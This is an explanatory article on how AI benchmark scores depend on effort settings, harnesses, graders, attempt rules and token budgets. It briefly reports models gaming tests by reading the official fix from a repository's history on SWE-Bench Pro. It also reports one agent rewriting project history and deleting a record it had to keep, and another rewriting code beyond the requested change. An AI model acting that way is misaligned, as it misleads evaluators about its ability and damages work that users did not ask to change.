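# How Frontier AI Models Are Compared on Benchmarks: Thinking Modes, Model Sizes, Closed Systems and Reporting Standards

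## What does a score in a benchmark table measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of marking the results. GPQA-Diamond, one of the simplest, has 198 multiple-choice science questions, each with four possible answers. A tester puts each question into a short written instruction (the prompt), sends it to the model, finds the chosen letter in the reply and checks it against the key. The score is the share of questions the model got right. In other benchmarks, the model may have to repair a program or fill in forms in a web browser over dozens of steps. The tester then also has to supply a computer for the model to work on and software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results.

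When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of such scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, including rivals. Most people who use these tables never run a test themselves. Within an hour of Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported the model's scores and costs for companies deciding which model to pay for. Researchers use the scores to judge how fast the field is moving, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, also counts the general public among the audience. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists benchmarks among the criteria for deciding that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

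### Reading a row with its footnotes

Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 covers fourteen benchmarks. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, tests whether a model's change to an open-source program is good enough for the project to accept. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. According to Franzen, Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium. These settings control how much a model thinks, meaning how much intermediate reasoning it writes while it works. Each company defines its own settings, so Google's Medium can't be directly compared with Anthropic's Xhigh. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) shows that more thinking doesn't always help, since Fable's score dropped to 45.7% at Max, the setting above Xhigh. Fable's eight-point lead over Carbon therefore reflects differences in both model and setting, and the row doesn't show what Carbon would have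 scored at High.

Elsewhere in the table, seven rows have a dash for Astra or Carbon, and the cybersecurity and biology scores in Fable's column are from Claude Mythos 5.2, as Vonk (2026) noticed in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and only organizations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use it.

OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has more detailed notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a row for ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. With the notes moved up beside the numbers, the row looks like this:

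| Column heading | Score | What the notes add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | Ran without the test's six-hour time limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | Ran without the test's six-hour time limit |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | The score comes from Mythos |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | The score comes from Mythos |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | No note |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | No score |

As far as the notes show, OpenAI lifted the time limit only for its own two models. OpenAI says they work fast enough for this to matter little, which is believable, but the page gives no score under the limit. More oddly, the 30.4% in the Fable 5.1 column is the score of Mythos, which people who pay for Fable 5.1 do not get. The heading is therefore wrong, although using Mythos makes the comparison fairer because OpenAI ran Astra on this test without the safeguards that customers get.

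According to a note under the table, every score is "the maximum at any effort". Neighbouring scores can therefore come from different thinking settings, and the table does not show which setting produced each one. OpenAI does not say who ran the Claude models on ExploitGym, but it says that it ran all three itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. It graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4, in line with the test's intended procedure. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, Claude Opus 5 answered instead, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 reflects answers from both models.

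### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported 68% for Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 when it announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The two models were tested on different sets of questions under different rules, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show that the more expensive model is about six points better.

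Fable took the original exam with tools. What this includes can vary from one release to the next. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, lists web search, code execution and an allowance of up to three million tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without these aids and 64.7% with them. Because answers to a published exam can turn up on the web, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss it, had another model check the transcripts for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Tools help some models more than others. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents, they add 5.5 points for Claude Mythos 5 and 10.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

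Opus 5.5's score comes from HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released later. The model gets no tools and one attempt at each question, and a second model judges whether its answer matches the key, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Tools probably raised Fable's score. The effect of the different questions is harder to predict, because removing faulty questions should raise a strong model's score, while keeping the most demanding ones would lower it. To compare Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, a buyer needs scores for both models on the same questions with the same tools.

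Scores on a whole index can also mislead when they come from different versions of it. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the newer model at 65. The 65.7 comes from version 4.1.1 of the index and the 65 from version 5, which averages a different set of tests, so the lower score does not mean that Fable got worse in two months. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs, it rose from 17.9% to 41.3% in Anthropic's table, as Vonk reports.

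### The parts of a score

All these differences are part of the configuration, which is everything about the tested system and the test run, beyond the model's name, that can change a score.

The *model version* is the exact system that produced the answers, including its safeguards and any fallback model that steps in when they block a request. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional outside testers of Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell whether a Mythos-class model or a lesser one was answering them. It also shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Artificial Analysis now includes the fallback in its label for the newer model, "Max, Default Fallback".

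In a *thinking mode*, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning effort* is the developer's setting for how much it writes. The *budget* is the maximum number of tokens, hours or steps allowed for the whole attempt. A small budget can by itself cause a low score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent flaws in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI attributes this to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, since the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

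A model runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets the rules for retrying and stopping. R&D World reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web: 84.3% for a single agent (a model working through a task step by step) and 88.5% for several working together. The same row lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4%, with no mention of either arrangement. Opus therefore leads by about four points or trails by a tenth of a point, depending on which of its scores is used. Some testers avoid this ambiguity by naming the harness along with the model, which makes clear that they are scoring a product as much as a model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a coding score of 59 for Carbon at high effort in Google's Antigravity CLI, against 62 for Opus 5.5 at max effort in Anthropic's Claude Code.

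Even the prompt for a multiple-choice question varies. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that each gave the model a different instruction. Their default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1. These differences may have little effect on scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance alone could explain that spread. Developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores also matched independent runs.

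The *task set* is the collection of problems used in a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has at least three FrontierCode scores: 64.5% on version 1.1 Extended and 53.3% on version 1.1 Main, both from OpenAI, and 42.8% on version 2.0, from Anthropic's table. The tasks differ between these versions, and effort and harness may differ too, so the 22-point drop from the highest score to the lowest doesn't show that the model got worse. Sometimes the tasks differ but no version number indicates it. According to Anthropic's system card, the long report on testing that accompanies a release, the labs used different tasks for the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench. Franzen considers the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber looser for that reason.

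The *grader* turns a model's output into a mark. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a second language model or a human. Changing the grader can change which model ranks first. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, separately scores how well a model meets a list of written requirements and how often judges prefer its work in head-to-head comparisons. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 leads on the requirements, while Opus 5.5 leads the head-to-head ranking by 1,800 points to 1,785.

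The last factor is the *rule for combining attempts*. Testers can give a model one try per task or average several runs, and both methods are called pass@1. They can also count a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds (pass@k), or take the most common of many answers (consensus voting). On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 88.0% with a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The release table lists only the 88.0%, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt score of 55.9%. If OpenAI had listed Astra's four-attempt score instead, Astra's lead would have grown from 32 points to 43 with no change in either model.

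### The Gemini Ultra launch

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from school mathematics to law. MMLU was probably the most quoted benchmark at the time. The score made Gemini Ultra the first model to pass the 89.8% that MMLU's creators had estimated for human experts. Google listed OpenAI's GPT-4 beside it at 86.4%.

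According to the small print under the two scores, the models were tested differently. GPT-4's result was "5-shot", meaning that the prompt contained five solved questions as examples before the one the model had to answer. Gemini Ultra wrote 32 worked answers to each question, and the majority answer counted if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, Google used a single answer, produced by always taking the model's most likely next token. Google set the threshold for agreement separately for each model, using questions it had set aside for the purpose.

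Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives figures for like-for-like comparisons. Google itself ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API for the 32-sample results.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch pairing: 32 samples with Google's rule against five examples | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |
| Five examples for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| 32 samples for both, plain majority vote | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
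| 32 samples for both, Google's rule | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

GPT-4 scores higher in two of the three like-for-like comparisons. Gemini Ultra leads only under the rule that Google devised, which gave GPT-4 no higher score than a plain vote did. The 90.0% was still a real result, and anyone prepared to pay for 32 answers to every question could in principle have obtained it. But the claim that Gemini Ultra beats human experts depends on the same rule. With five examples and one answer, it scores six points below them.

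## How much does a score depend on how long the model thinks?

Google raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by having the model answer every question 32 times. That took more *inference compute*, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. Current models can use far more than that in a single attempt, mostly by thinking for longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% at its lowest effort setting and 55.4% at its second-highest, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. That 12.4-point difference is often larger than the gap between rival models in a release table. On some other benchmarks, more thinking doesn't raise the score, and on a few it lowers it.

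### How one run can use more computation

A model's intermediate reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to many thousands. On a test of single questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, this reasoning accounts for almost all the extra computation.

Agents can also take more turns, each consisting of a command and its result. Extra turns let the model check its work and recover from mistakes, but each one takes more computation as the run goes on, because the model must process the earlier turns again. A long run can eventually exceed the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness can then replace the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes, so the run can continue (*context compaction*).

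A tester can also let the model submit several answers in the same run. Each new answer can refine the previous one or take a different approach, based on what the model has already tried. Some testers also tell the model whether each answer was right, which people aren't told during an ordinary exam.

### Effort levels and token budgets

A token budget ends the run when the tokens run out, whereas an effort level, such as "low" or "high", sets no fixed number of tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about the different ways they build these levels. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords in their instructions. With Alibaba's Qwen3, software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches the limit. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, while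 Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. "High" therefore need not mean the same amount of thinking for models from different developers.

Models also differ in which thinking levels they offer. High is the third of five levels for GPT-5.6, but the lower of two for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose other level is max. Leaderboards still rank such models together. In a ranking for spreadsheet work on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, Gemini 4 Argon at High leads with 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at "Adaptive/Max" with 30.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5, listed without a setting, with 29.1%, and GPT-6 Astra at Max with 22.9%. Readers can't tell from these labels which model thought the longest.

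### Raising the budget on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how scores change when models get far more tokens than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models in the same harness on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The paper also reanalysed earlier AISI runs on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models.

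Models could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, with effort set to xhigh for Anthropic's models and high for OpenAI's. The harness compacted a run's history when it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run once three submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer.

On the five main benchmarks, each model did ten runs of every task. In five runs, the model received only a neutral acknowledgement after each answer. In the other five, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (or its partial score, on HealthBench) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer.

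McFadyen and colleagues then drew a curve of score against tokens. For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be the best score that any submission achieved, and *κᵢ* the number of tokens the model had used when it first achieved it. At a budget of *t* tokens, the score of that run is

*Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ* if *κᵢ ≤ t*, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average of *Sᵢ(t)* over all runs. A run that solves its task after 2 million tokens therefore counts as a failure at a budget of 1 million and a success at 3 million. This means one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. The curve can never fall, because a model keeps its credit even if it later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When only the first or only the last submission counted, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench.

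The gains over the usual budgets vary widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks in the sample | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
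| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure is unreliable. It comes from only twelve problems, so 11.7 points means the average model solved about 1.4 more of them. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the public problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the gain from a larger budget comes from being able to answer again. The gain was 15.5 points when the harness told the model whether it was right and 8.3 points when it did not. With feedback, models improved by 25.2 points between their first submission and their best, and most of that improvement took twelve or thirteen submissions. Without feedback, they improved by 9.3 points. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model could not simply work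 through the options, but it could still keep guessing. The 8.3-point gain is a better guide to the effect of a larger budget on a normal exam, though it still overstates that effect because any correct submission counts.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small when measured from the top of the range of usual budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, starts at 1 million tokens and finds that going to 10 million raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Published budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro start at or below 1 million tokens, so a low score on either could still result from a small budget. But on HealthBench, all six models had stopped improving before 16,000 tokens, and using more than 600 times that amount added almost nothing.

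Models can make use of the most tokens on cybersecurity tasks. The first of the two AISI benchmarks has 71 short hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens each, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. About 8% of the challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

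AISI found that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that could never have solved the task.

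Hours of running time have a similar effect. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, let five models work on 134 real-world tasks for up to 12 hours and found that their average scores closely follow

*S(t) = S*max */ (1 + (t*mid */ t)^β)*.

Here *S*max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time at which the model reaches half of that ceiling, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. With ByteDance's fitted values, the formula gives about 30% for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 after one hour, but after twelve hours Opus leads by 51% to 48%. GPT-5.5 has the higher fitted ceiling, 60% against 55%, so by the formula it would overtake Opus after several days. Nobody ran the models for that long, and the formula may not hold outside the range ByteDance measured.

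### Why small budgets hide recent progress

McFadyen and colleagues also examined why newer models score higher. They separated *reach*, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, from *reliability*, the share of runs in which it solves those tasks, and *efficiency*, the number of output tokens a solution takes. The analysis covered the five main benchmarks and the hacking challenges.

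Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could have skewed the efficiency result. But the pattern was much the same when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

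Newer models pull ahead mainly by solving more and harder tasks, often using many tokens. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. Much of that difference doesn't appear when the token budget is small.

The token budget can greatly change estimates of progress. AISI uses an 80% *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take a human before a model's chance of completing it falls below 80%. For the best models on its hacking challenges, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. These are fitted estimates from one narrow type of task. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set.

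### The same model at every effort level

Most users choose an effort level and never set a budget of millions of tokens. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of that choice by running eight models at up to five settings each, with the same tasks, prompts and harness. Most of the team works at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models.

Two of their benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, consist of single questions. Models had ten attempts at each of the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2026 and four at each question in GPQA-Diamond. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89 tasks and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, are agent benchmarks, and each model had one attempt per task at each level. Running the OpenAI and Anthropic models at max was too expensive, so the results for those models stop at xhigh.

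On the single questions, more effort usually helps. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at xhigh on AIME. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve on GPQA-Diamond and went from 91.0% to 93.1%. Terminal-Bench is much less orderly:

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | – |
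| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | – | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | – | – | 71.9% | – | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | – | 64.0% | – | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | – | 37.1% |

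Only Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher at their top thinking level than at any other. Sonnet 5 scored as well with thinking off as at xhigh, and 18 points higher than at low. It also scored higher with thinking off than at low on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, so the gap is probably not a fluke of one benchmark. With thinking off, a model can still reason in its visible output, and as an agent it can also compensate by taking more turns.

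The small drops in score at the highest thinking levels are less convincing. With 89 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about nine or ten points either way. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed, a split that chance would often produce. Sun and colleagues checked this against published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each level. Sonnet 5 solved 90 of those tasks in at least one run at high but only 85 at xhigh, gaining seven and losing twelve. Such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. The results are good evidence that the top level is often not worth paying for, but only weak evidence that it lowers scores.

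On SWE-Bench Pro, at least some of the apparent benefit of thinking came from looking up the answer. Sol improved from 61.4% at low to 77.3% at xhigh on the standard version, but the test environment included the project's version history, which often contained the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low and on 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most of the internet, Sol scored 59.1% at both levels, and Sonnet 5 went from gaining 25 points with more effort to losing about seven. Some of the other models still benefited from more effort, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% to 70.5%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but all eight models scored lower at their top level when they couldn't look up the fix.

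Costs went up far more reliably than scores. To measure costs fairly, Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every level. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, and calls to the model nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. The largest cost increase in the study was 42-fold. Turning thinking off doesn't always save money. On one set of tasks, Luna averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low, and cost more than four times as much with thinking off.

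When the model was asked to pick its own thinking level from the task description, its choices were not consistently better than random ones. Starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only after a failure worked better. For Sol on Terminal-Bench, this approach raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest level. However, it requires a reliable way to tell whether the first attempt failed, and it gives the model a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts at xhigh solved even more tasks, but at a higher cost.

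### Which tasks benefit

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. An agent can run a program or try an attack, see whether it worked, and use the result in its next attempt. A model in a medical conversation has no comparable way to test its answers, which may be why HealthBench scores barely moved. This explanation fits the results, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that HealthBench's automated grading or their own harness could also be the cause.

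*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) compared thinking models with versions that do not think. Thinking consistently improved results on hard problems and puzzles, and used a few thousand extra tokens. Thinking in text did not yet bring notable gains on questions about images, and it made Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeepSeek models worse at following precise instructions. All these models are now more than a year old, and the result for images in particular may no longer hold.

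A test can also be too easy to show a difference between thinking settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% at both high and max on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual logic puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max.

How much thinking raises a score depends on the model as well as the type of task. *What FrontierCode actually tells*, by criticalinsights, gives scores for FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, read off a published chart. Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at the low thinking level to 31% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every level.

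### When more effort lowers the score

FrontierCode also has the best-explained case of a score that falls with more thinking. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has five thinking levels, from low to max. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, citing Anthropic's system card, lists its score on the 100-task version of FrontierCode 1.1 as 53.4% at medium. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say they run each model five times at every available level and report the score from the best level. Opus 5 therefore did no better at high, xhigh or max than at medium.

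This happens because FrontierCode marks the scope of a change as well as whether the code works, which is all that most programming benchmarks check. Its automated checks cover which files the model changed, how many lines it added and whether the change stays where it belongs. If the change breaks a rule that the maintainers consider essential, the whole task scores zero, even if the code works.

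At higher effort levels, Opus 5 tends to tidy up code it wasn't asked to change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers. At low effort, Opus 5 fixed a problem by changing a single character, while at xhigh it made the same fix and also rewrote 34 lines around it. Which answer is better depends on what the user wants, but a maintainer who must review every changed line has good reason to prefer the first.

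Opus 5.5 shows the same tendency. In Cognition's leaderboard data from October 2026, its best FrontierCode 1.1 score was 54.6%, again at medium effort. Claude Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0 drops only between xhigh and max.

Opus 5 also scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two other programming tests, Frontier-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. FrontierCode's scope rule doesn't explain these drops, since Frontier-Bench is a separate benchmark despite its similar name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* shows the Frontier-Bench drop in its charts of the score at each effort level. Anthropic ran that test itself, with five attempts per task, and Opus 4.8 handled any request that a safeguard blocked.

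More checking can also lead a model to produce work that the grader rejects. In one Terminal-Bench task that Sun and colleagues examined, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. It checked more at the max level than at the lower one, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that had to stay. The run at the lower level passed.

Many reported drops in score are too small to need an explanation. Opus 4.7 scored 55.4% at xhigh and 54.7% at max on Humanity's Last Exam, a difference that could easily be chance on 2,500 questions. Even developers can make mistakes about which level scored highest. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 system card to change the model's best level on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from max to high.

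Because the highest thinking level isn't always the best, benchmarks need a rule for choosing one. FrontierCode uses each model's best level, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* follows the same rule in its chart. This shows what each model can do once someone has found its best level, but it slightly favours models with more levels, since each is another chance of a lucky result. FrontierSWE, a test of software projects that run for up to 20 hours each, uses every model's highest level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. The choice of rule can change a ranking. In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, Kimi K3 ranks second of the eight models when each is scored at its best level, and fourth when each is scored at the highest level tested.

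## How can models be compared when they spend different amounts of computation?

In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, Kimi K3 ranks second or fourth, depending on which thinking level is used. A tester can avoid picking one level by running each model at several and plotting its scores as a curve against the computation used. If two models' curves cross, one scores higher with less computation and the other with more, so no single ranking suits every reader.

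On some benchmarks, scores level off as the token budget grows, and the choice of budget beyond that point hardly affects the comparison. HealthBench scores, for example, had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. On benchmarks where scores keep rising, the tester has to choose how to summarise the curve of score against budget, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

### Ways to summarise a curve

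Let *s(x)* be a model's score when it uses *x* tokens, dollars or minutes per task. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a catalogue of the numbers that testers derive from curves of *s(x)*.

The most common measure is the *score at fixed spending*, *s(b)*, where *b* is a budget that applies to every model. It is easy to understand, but the choice of *b* may determine which model scores highest.

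The *score at the plateau* is the score once more spending adds almost nothing, so the tester has to define "almost nothing". McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget tested, *X*, with the score at half of it:

*g = (s(X) − s(X/2)) / log₁₀ 2*

Dividing the gain from doubling the budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives *g*, the gain per tenfold increase. The paper calls the curve flat if *g* is below one point. On TerminalBench, none of the six models it tested met that condition at 10 million tokens.

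A buyer who needs a certain quality may prefer to compare models by the *spending needed for a fixed score*, the smallest *x* for which *s(x)* reaches a target. This measure is undefined for a model that never reaches the target.

The *cost per success* also takes failed attempts into account. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem. Suppose an attempt costs *C* dollars on average and succeeds with probability *R*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The first success then comes on attempt *n* with probability (1 − *R*)ⁿ⁻¹*R*, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/*R*. The expected cost of one correct answer is therefore

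*v = C / R*.

If a model costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, a correct answer costs $0.50 on average, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. This formula leaves out the cost of checking which attempt succeeded. Checking a program with good automatic tests costs almost nothing, but paying a lawyer to read ten draft contracts may cost far more than generating them.

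The formula can be applied to a whole benchmark in two ways, which give different results. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt on each of two problems and solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The costs per success are $1.11 and $10, so retrying until both are solved costs an average of $5.56 per problem. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate instead gives $2, the cost per solved problem if each problem gets one attempt. A single impossible problem would make the first average infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by adding a human expert, who takes over whenever that is cheaper.

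On their figures, which model is cheapest depends heavily on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost $0.000048 with the small Llama-3.1-8B and about 400 times as much with o1, an early thinking model from OpenAI. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with the expert available, a correct answer cost $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with Llama, presumably because the expert had to solve most of the problems when paired with Llama. These models and prices are from 2024 and early 2025, so only the pattern is still relevant.

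The *frontier* covers many models at once. For each amount of spending, it gives the best score that any model achieves for that amount or less:

*F(x)* = the highest *s(y)* of any model, over all *y ≤ x*.

If a model is nowhere on the frontier, a buyer can always get at least the same score from another model without paying more.

### A worked example

Two invented models show how much the choice of summary matters. At *x* thousand tokens per task, model A scores 40 + 10 log₁₀ *x* percent and model B scores 50 + 4 log₁₀ *x* percent. Every tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 percentage points to A's score and 4 to B's. A costs $10 per million tokens and B costs $2.

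The two scores are equal when 10 = 6 log₁₀ *x*, which gives about 46,000 tokens. Below that, B scores higher, and above it A does.

| Summary | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 10,000 tokens | 50.0% | 54.0% | B |
| Score at 100,000 tokens | 60.0% | 58.0% | A |
| Score at $1 per task | 60.0% | 60.8% | B |
| Score at $10 per task | 70.0% | 64.8% | A |
| Cost of scoring 58% | $0.63 | $0.20 | B |
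| Cost of scoring 65% | $3.16 | $11.25 | A |
| Average cost ÷ average success rate, at 100,000 tokens | $1.67 | $0.34 | B |
| Score at the plateau | None | None | – |

To score 58%, A needs about 63,000 tokens and B needs 100,000, but B costs less than a third as much because its tokens are much cheaper. The curves also cross at a different point when plotted against dollars instead of tokens. They meet at about $1.36 per task, where A has used 136,000 tokens and B 679,000. B scores higher below that price and A scores higher above it, so the frontier follows B up to $1.36 and A from there.

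B has a lower cost per success than A at every equal token budget, and both models have their lowest cost per success at the smallest budgets. A buyer who relied on this measure alone would choose B with very short runs and keep retrying. That works if every task has some chance of success on each try, but if some tasks need a long run, no number of short attempts will solve them.

Both formulas rise forever, so neither model has a plateau. Real scores can't exceed 100%, which A's formula reaches at a billion tokens, or $10,000 per task. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would report 70% for A and 62% for B, and a reader could easily mistake those figures for the models' limits.

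### Tokens, dollars or minutes

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, because developers bill for them even when they hide the reasoning. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and models split the same text into tokens differently. Input and output tokens also have different prices. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), so a run of a million tokens could cost from $5 to $30.

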